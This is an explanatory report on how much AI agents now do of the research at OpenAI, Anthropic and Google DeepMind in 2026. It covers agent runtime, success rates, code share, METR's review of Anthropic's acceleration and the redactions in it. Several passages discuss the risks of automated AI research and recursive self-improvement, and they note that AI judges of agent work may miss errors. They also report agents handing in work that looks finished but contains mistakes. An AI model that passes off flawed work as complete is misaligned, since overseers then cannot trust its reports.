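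The definition of the 2028 researcher is looser. OpenAI describes a system that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. Kahn takes this to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Hvylya describes a fully automated system of many agents for problems too large or complex for people alone. The important difference from the intern is that the researcher could choose its own questions. Pachocki isn't ready to hand over that kind of work. He says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* that in a weekend AI can finish experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but he wouldn't let it design a whole complex system.

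OpenAI says that building an automated researcher doesn't commit it to rapid recursive self-improvement. The difference between the two is small, because even a supervised system that advances deep learning would speed up the development of its successors.

Anthropic has made a forecast rather than set a deadline. Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, a view he called reluctant (quoted in Alberto, 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing down, and expects it would slow or pause its own work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It has not waited for such an agreement, and it appointed Karpathy 15 days after Clark published his forecast.

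Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that being at the frontier was "priority zero" (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). He credited self-improvement with speeding up the development of Gemini, but said human oversight would remain essential (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). Agents already control part of the compute reserved for Gemini and run experiments with it on their own, and their share is set to grow, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026).

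The lab's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, published six weeks earlier, was more cautious. Based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, it found no significant overall acceleration of research. People were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) contrasts this with Google co-founder Sergey Brin's claim, made at about the same time, that the company was starting on the path to recursive self-improvement. Executives have commercial reasons to emphasise that path, and may play down risks in a safety report for the same reasons.

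### Why outsiders feel they have to join

Karpathy changed his mind about agents within a few months. In October 2025 he dismissed their work as "slop", and in late December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, as Alberto recounts. By March he worried about staying outside the labs. He told the podcast's host, Sarah Guo, that the labs were opaque and that an outsider's judgement "fundamentally will start to drift" without knowing what was coming. He thought it might be best to move back and forth between working inside and outside the labs. When he joined Anthropic in May, he expected the next few years to be "especially formative".

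In the same interview, Karpathy made a good case against joining. People at the labs have a large financial stake in a technology that may change society dramatically, and they feel pressure to say some things and avoid others. An employee can contribute ideas but may have little influence when the stakes are highest. He said he felt "more aligned with humanity" outside the labs.

He also suggested a way for outsiders to compete. Volunteers across the internet could each run agents that look for improvements to a model's training code, and a trusted group would check the results. Checking an improvement takes a single run, even though finding it might take 10,000 attempts. The group would need safeguards because running strangers' code is dangerous. Members of such a network might discover better methods, but they wouldn't learn what the labs' unreleased models can do.

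Some work can hardly be done outside the lab that develops the model. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a large philanthropic funder, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out its principles. Only Anthropic can train Claude on such a document, although outsiders can criticise it.

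Joe Benton made the opposite move in the summer of 2026, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He describes colleagues who feel trapped because they fear that less conscientious people will replace them if they leave, but may take part in enormous harm if they stay.

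The fear of being replaced by someone worse is a reason to stay only if the replacement really would be worse and the job has some influence over what the lab does. The same reasoning can count against joining, because a new recruit adds little to safety if the lab could easily find someone equally careful. Carlsmith's and Benton's choices conflict less than they first appear to, because shaping a model requires working inside the company, while providing a credible check on the company requires some independence from it.

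### Do agents replace researchers or make taste more valuable?

Karpathy said in March that the thousand or so researchers at a frontier lab were "automating themselves away". He recalled telling colleagues at OpenAI that they would all be out of a job if they succeeded.

OpenAI's November report gives this view some support. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, but they had developed some ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex. According to Infobae, one researcher said their own idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring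 still credited people with every idea they named.

The opposing argument is that good judgement becomes more valuable when experiments take less work to run. In the earlier example, the exceptional researcher gets useful insights from three experiments in ten, and the very good one gets them from two. If each runs ten experiments a year, the exceptional researcher is one insight ahead, but that lead grows to ten if agents and enough compute allow each of them to run 100. Anthropic says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so somebody has to choose well among them. Karpathy has made a similar point about programmers. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that the best people gain "a lot more than 10x" from agents.

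This advantage lasts only while agents are worse than people at choosing experiments. Labs could run thousands of copies of an agent that also found three insights in ten experiments, and the exceptional researcher would no longer add much. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than agents at choosing research directions, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists research judgement and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses. But one pretraining researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long.

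Hiring in 2026 fits the second argument better, at least for prominent researchers. If agents were already replacing them, labs should have competed less for them as the agents improved. Instead, labs kept recruiting people such as John Jumper and Noam Shazeer, and some of the new jobs, including Karpathy's and Lilian Weng's, exist because of the agents. OpenAI also hired more people for safety and alignment, which helped raise documented working time in that area by 77 percent between January and September.

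These appointments are much weaker evidence about ordinary researchers, whose arrivals and departures rarely make the news. The staff who would give up 40 percent of their team to keep their agents presumably did not count themselves in that 40 percent. Both arguments could therefore be right, because agents could take over work that a lab would otherwise give to junior staff and also make the people who direct them more valuable. That would create a problem later, since researchers usually develop taste by spending years on the kind of work that agents now do.

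## How much of the labs' research do AI agents do?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published measurements of their agents' work in 2026. Some cover how long agents run or how much code they write. Others are attempts to measure whether the agents did what people asked, which is harder but more informative.

### Agent-workdays and dollars

At the start of the year, the median OpenAI researcher used coding agents only a little. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of agent runtime each) for every workday of human labour, according to OpenAI's September report.

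eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure into 24.8 hours of runtime for each eight-hour human day. This doesn't mean that agents did three days' worth of research per person per day. Several agents can run at once, and the total includes subagents, which an agent launches to handle part of its task. An agent that spends eight hours on the wrong bug also adds as much to the total as one that fixes the right bug.

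By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May, as Infobae reports. But this is an average over calendar days, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, it corresponds to

5.7 × 7/5 ≈ 8 agent-workdays per human workday,

so runtime probably more than doubled in about two months. Much of it comes from running agents side by side. In mid-October more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and over 10 percent ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

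Spending has grown even faster. The median researcher used about $600 worth of agents a day in August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use went from about $7,000 to $11,000 and then $23,000. The gap between the two widened in dollars, which fits OpenAI's conclusion that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead, but the ratio fell from about 12 in August to 7 in September, then rose to 10 in October. Because these figures use customer prices, a switch to a more expensive model would raise them even if the agents did the same work.

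Token counts show the largest increases. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median employee in a legal role, the increase was 13-fold. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* gives a 124-fold rise for the typical research employee between December and the September report. Multiples this large mostly reflect how little people used agents at first. Someone who goes from one page of output a day to 50 pages of code and logs isn't doing 50 times as much research.

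OpenAI's September report also includes a more direct measure of research, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August in data that begin in January 2025. Greater use of Codex was associated with more experiments, but OpenAI's supply of compute also grew, and researchers with more chips would probably have run more experiments even without Codex.

Requests for help also declined. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people. This is fairly good evidence that agents have taken over this kind of help, because researchers could still have asked a colleague and chose not to.

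### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents finish a research task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work:

| Task | Completed without help |
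|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be correct and fast across a very large number of chips, and a change that passes a simple test may still slow the system down under heavy load. Monitoring questions are usually clearer, such as whether a run has crashed or the model has stopped improving. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Watching a full-scale pretraining run takes more judgement, and the 79 percent may be weak evidence about that if most of the runs that agents watch are small experiments.

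A success rate of 46 percent can save a lot of time or none, depending on how long the results take to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time is

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours,

a saving of almost a third. If checking takes an hour and a half, the expected time is 3.1 hours, and the researcher would have done better without the agent. In practice a failed attempt often leaves something useful behind, and the researcher can do other work while the agent runs. But checking can be slow, and TechRadar reports that work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

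### How an AI classifier judges success

People can't read every session, so OpenAI uses what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that examines the record of a task and decides whether the agent that did the task succeeded. For example, if a researcher asked an agent to make a data-loading program twice as fast, the classifier might look for a timing test and check whether the researcher kept the new code and whether she had to step in.

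The September report used this method but left out tasks where the classifier couldn't determine what had happened, which can change the result considerably. If 20 of 100 tasks are left out and the classifier labels 40 of the other 80 as successes, the reported success rate is 50 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. The uncertain tasks may well include more failures than average, since a researcher who gives up on an agent's work may leave no record of why.

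The September and November figures also measure different things. In September, a task could count as a success even if a person had stepped in, but the November report's 46 and 35 percent cover only what agents did on their own.

Each task's time band is also based on an estimate of human effort, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If the estimates are too high, short tasks are counted as long ones, which makes the agents look better at long tasks than they are.

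OpenAI itself warns that the tasks researchers delegate may have changed. Imagine that the agents' abilities stay exactly the same, at 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code. If 20 percent of the delegated tasks are monitoring and the rest are serving code, the overall success rate is

0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 25 ≈ 36 percent.

If researchers later delegate equal numbers of both, the rate rises to 52 percent without any improvement in the agents. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI found that between January and August the use of agents grew especially quickly for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder problems, which lowers the rate.

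A change in the mix of tasks is unlikely to explain the whole increase. In March the agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which is lower than their recent rate for every kind of work in the table. Unless the March tasks were mostly of some harder kind not listed there, the agents must have improved at some kinds of work. A lab could settle the question by giving every new model the same fixed set of real tasks, although the set would gradually stop resembling what researchers do.

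### What OpenAI's researchers think of the agents

The staff who would give up 40 percent of their team to keep their agents for three months were, in effect, estimating the agents' value. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, then each person does

100 / 60 ≈ 1.7

times as much with agents. This assumes that output is proportional to the number of people. If colleagues mostly compete for the same chips, losing 40 percent of them costs less than 40 percent of the output, and the implied uplift is smaller.

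Anthropic's staff poll gave a higher figure, fourfold, but respondents compared Claude with no AI and judged their own output rather than their team's. Neither figure comes from an experiment in which some researchers worked without agents.

When OpenAI asked who had the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, only the pretraining researchers gave Codex any credit, and only for the later model. One of them said Codex had identified key insights while they worked together, Infobae reports.

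These answers depend on memory and on what counts as an idea. After a long conversation with an agent, a researcher may not remember who first suggested something, and people tend to give themselves too much credit. The agent may also have taken its suggestion from a published paper. Still, the researchers had the same reasons to claim credit with both models, so the change between the two is more informative than either answer alone. But data from one team over about two months is too little to establish a trend.

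*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that researchers considered AI worse than people at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Some complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone tried it at a larger scale.

### Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given figures of 90 percent or more, but those include scripts and experimental code as well as production code.

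The 80 percent is probably too low even for merged code. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. If people had written a fifth of that themselves, each would have been writing

0.2 × 8 = 1.6

times as much by hand as before. That is hard to believe of engineers who now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude. One employee had written no code for about five months. Anthropic offers a better explanation: its records miss some of Claude's work, and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

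Neither figure measures how much more the engineers achieved, as Anthropic itself warns. For example, an engineer might add a feature by changing 40 lines of a shared program. An agent might instead copy the program and alter the copy, which adds 200 lines. By line count, the agent did five times as much, but it also left the company with two programs to maintain.

The additional code may also be less valuable because it comes from work that was never a priority. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic mentions such long-deferred cleanup as work that would not otherwise have happened. If so, the fixes reduced errors but didn't save the company four years of labour.

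Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. Claude also reviews proposed code changes before they are merged. When Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The people who wrote and checked the code had missed those bugs, so an automated reviewer can be useful even if it misses most of them.

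### Anthropic's hardest tasks

Anthropic sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. At the hardest level, Claude succeeded in 76 percent of sessions in May 2026, up from about 26 percent six months earlier.

In one of these problems, tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days of work.

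The case shows what an agent can do when everything goes well. METR (2026) cautions that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them. The 76 percent figure is better evidence because it also covers failures.

The copy of Claude that judged the sessions counted one as a success only if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. But users don't correct mistakes they overlook, so some faulty sessions probably count as successes. The judge may also miss the same kinds of mistakes as the model it is judging. As at OpenAI, the engineers chose which tasks to delegate. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can affect the rates in the short term.

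Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for the work that Claude "leads" comes from the R&D Automation Index, a broader measure it published in September. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none reached level 5, full automation.

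Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, to produce the index, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index could miss some human judgement, because a researcher who decides that a project isn't worth starting may leave no written record, while an agent's completed task leaves plenty of text. Anthropic acknowledges that labs have no standard method for measuring automation and that using AI to evaluate work done by AI is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

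Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it does not mean that people have 26 percent more free time, because they still have to supervise the work Claude leads, and the tasks it took over first may have been short.

### Google DeepMind's code changes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. AI writes more than 75 percent of the lab's production code, a share close to Anthropic's. Google DeepMind also found that people had completely handed over 7.5 percent of proposed code changes to an agent in April and 11.9 percent in September, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. The rest still needed human work, and a person checks every change before release.

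The two measures are compatible because one counts lines of code and the other counts changes that agents complete alone. For example, a lab might make ten changes of 100 lines each. An agent completes one of them alone. In each of the other nine, it writes 80 lines, and an engineer corrects the approach and writes the last 20. AI has then written 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82 percent, but has completed only 10 percent of the changes by itself. A lab can therefore report that AI writes most of its code while its agents still need engineers' help with most changes.

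The share of changes that are fully delegated is still increasing, but two data points are too few to predict when it will reach a majority. It would reach 50 percent in about April 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by the same proportion each month.

Google DeepMind also has an internal test of fixed tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon solves about half of them. Changes in what engineers delegate don't affect this result.

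Vihan Jain, who leads the lab's work on self-improvement and AI for science, described a different sign of progress. He wrote that self-improvement speeds up when a post-training team asks for a larger allowance of Argon instead of more chips. Such a team gives up extra chips, while the OpenAI staff only answered a hypothetical question. But Jain didn't say how often this happens, and a single team could have many reasons for its request.

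### Comparing the three labs

The labs' most informative figures count work that agents completed or led:

| Lab | What it counted | Earlier | Latest | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-to-four-hour research tasks done without help | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | AI classifier |
| OpenAI | Four-to-eight-hour research tasks done without help | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | AI classifier |
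| Anthropic | Open-ended coding sessions that needed no correction | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May) | Claude as judge |
| Anthropic | Research and development work that Claude leads | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) | Internal work records |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes fully delegated to an agent | 7.5% (April) | 11.9% (September) | Count of code changes |

It would be a mistake to rank the labs by these percentages. OpenAI's success rates and Anthropic's 76 percent cover only work that someone gave to an agent. Google DeepMind's figure covers all proposed changes, including those that no one tried to delegate. If its engineers handed over a third of their changes and the agents completed 36 percent of these alone, the result would be

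1/3 × 36 ≈ 12 percent,

almost exactly what the lab reported. Its agents could therefore be about as reliable as OpenAI's on the tasks they receive.

Anthropic's 76 percent and OpenAI's 46 percent are also hard to compare. OpenAI groups tasks by how long a person would need, and Anthropic by how clearly the engineer has defined the problem. These groups don't match, because a clearly defined problem may take longer than a vague one. The two AI judges could also rate the same session differently.

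All five figures rose during the period even though the labs used different methods, so a flaw in any one method is unlikely to explain the increase. The size of the increase is much less certain because each company published its own results and could choose which measures to report.

### Which phases remain mostly human?

Of Epoch AI's six phases, deciding what to work on still relies most on people. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of its agents' output tokens in August. Tokens are a poor measure of planning, since a single sentence can cancel a project whose code may run to thousands of lines. But Google DeepMind's senior staff also described people as essential for choosing directions, and Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals.

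People also do most of the design work, at least for the main idea of a new model. The pretraining researchers' conversations with Codex are the clearest exception so far. Agents are probably more useful for smaller design decisions within a project that a quick experiment can check, such as which setting to test next.

Building is the part of research that has changed most in volume, because AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But agents are still unreliable at it. TechRadar reported that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 43 percent of tasks that involved building research infrastructure between August and October. People still have to say what they want, notice when an agent has misunderstood, and check code that must work at scale.

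Agents can monitor most of the experiments people assign to them, but they complete only about a third of the launches on their own. A launch requires many settings to be right at once, and a wrong setting can waste a lot of compute before anyone notices.

OpenAI's agents did better at analysis (a 58 percent success rate) and best at communication (69 percent). Both phases include routine jobs such as making a chart or summarising a day's results. The researchers have a low opinion of AI's scientific judgement, which suggests that they still prefer to decide for themselves what a surprising result means and whether to believe it.

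## Has AI progress become faster as a result?

Agents do much more of the labs' research than they did a year ago, which could speed up progress a lot or hardly at all. Showing that AI has sped up AI progress requires evidence that models are improving faster than before, and that AI caused the change rather than extra chips, extra staff or luck. The evidence for faster improvement is better than the evidence for its cause, because a lab can track its models' scores over time but can't rerun the year without AI.

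### A trial with an unexpected result

In 2025 METR ran a small experiment to test whether AI speeds up individual programmers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

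The trial covered the tools of early 2025 and people who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. It soon went out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR started a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In an update the following February, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones 4 percent less. Neither estimate ruled out zero effect. Coding agents had spread by then, and many developers kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

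This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other five, so it saves her 15 of 40 hours, or 37.5 percent. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no saving.

In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR said that newer models probably sped developers up, but that its trial had become a poor way to measure by how much. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure the speedup on single tasks, not the pace of a whole lab.

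### How an index turns test scores into a pace

Models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark, so a single benchmark can't show a trend over many years. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known is Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has its own version, the AECI.

The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

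score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

For example, if a = 0.1, a model with an ability of 140 scores 88 percent on a benchmark of difficulty 120 and 27 percent on one of difficulty 150. Its successor, with an ability of 150, scores 95 and 50 percent. The score rises by 7 percentage points on the easy benchmark and 23 on the hard one, but both increases reflect the same 10-point gain in ability.

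The pace is the slope of a line through the models' scores over time. If a lab's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, its progress became 1.9 times as fast.

Even a constant slope means rapid progress. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point gain on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a doubling in the length of task a model can complete. That length would quadruple every year if the index rose 10 points a year, and grow about 14-fold if it rose 19.

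The main weakness of an index is that its points are not a fixed unit, as kilograms are. Whether a gain from 150 to 160 equals one from 140 to 150 depends on what the statistician assumes about the difficulty of tasks. A different assumption can widen the gaps between high scores and make recent progress look faster.

### Anthropic's estimates before November

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this argument. The survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

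More fundamentally, METR criticized the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because later tests and several months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate a key area of research. But it said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that much of the remaining evidence came from internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published.

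In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

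Anthropic's public statement was therefore accurate by the company's own central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 rather than 1.97. METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

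The published estimates rose during the autumn. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave a speed-up factor of at least 1.5 in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the one on Haiku 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's later conclusion is a little more credible because its staff had to change their minds to reach it.

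### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a lab's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and held about 15 interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and data on training compute, headcount and spending on agents. They also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration.

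METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. It did not ask to try the unreleased models and instead relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

The scores of three unreleased Anthropic models made a lasting change look more plausible. With only the public models, a sceptic could have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic gave METR the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for the unreleased models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September and Model 4 in September to October, the article says. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that these models also explain why METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku report.

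To put released and unreleased models on the same timeline, METR could use the day on which each became available to most Anthropic employees. It then compared the growth of the AECI before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
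| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the two years before it. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to model the difficulty of tasks. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 times the earlier pace, which would be almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

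METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including other developers' models would distort the comparison.

The measured acceleration also depends on the starting period. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leaders, and METR itself warns that the company's early growth may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration instead of 1.9-fold.

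The overall judgement of about two drew on interviews and other internal evidence as well as the index, and the team was not unanimous. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to more open-ended work. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes it harder to tell the newest models apart.

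The estimate could also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical impact.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute kept growing, but no faster than before, and steady growth in compute should produce roughly steady progress on the index.

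The acceleration could still have several causes, including more staff, better data and more compute for experiments. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI.

The 80 percent applies to the increase in pace, not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the pace was 1 before and is 2 now, the increase is 1, and AI accounts for 0.8 of it. Without the added AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress

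2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast. If the true pace is only 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.4 / 1.08 ≈ 1.3. Both results leave out any help from AI that Anthropic's researchers already had before October 2025.

The 80 percent figure is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

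Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, two economists whose work Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a lab can also spend on staff, data and experiments. It is harder to reconcile with an 80 percent share for AI, unless the spending includes the agents themselves. Spending more on agents increases both a lab's inputs and its use of AI in research, so the two explanations overlap.

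The staff's own estimates were far higher. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because a gain in one person's output doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

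The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up by 20 percent when it had slowed them down by 19 percent. The Anthropic staff are unlikely to be wrong about the direction of the effect, given how much work their agents now complete. But since people can misjudge the effect by that much, the difference between 12-fold and 4-fold in a quick poll means very little. The doubling between polls may be more informative, if people exaggerated about as much in both.

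METR found that the acceleration comes mainly from people using AI as an assistant. On its own, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic removed from the study

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence.

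According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would especially help determine how much of the acceleration came from AI. For example, the case for AI as the cause would be much stronger if algorithmic efficiency had improved twice as fast in the areas where agents did most of the work, but the index alone can't show whether it did.

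Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduces, he defended them by saying that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about.

Safety is a reasonable argument for deleting a description of which methods work. It is a less convincing argument for deleting a single number, such as how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, because rivals would learn little from it about how to achieve that growth. Such a number might still matter commercially to a company preparing to sell shares. Outsiders can't tell which of McCandlish's two reasons explains a particular deletion.

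METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, which makes its independence important. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

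Publishing all the evidence would still have left the question open. METR says much of the unpublished evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it.

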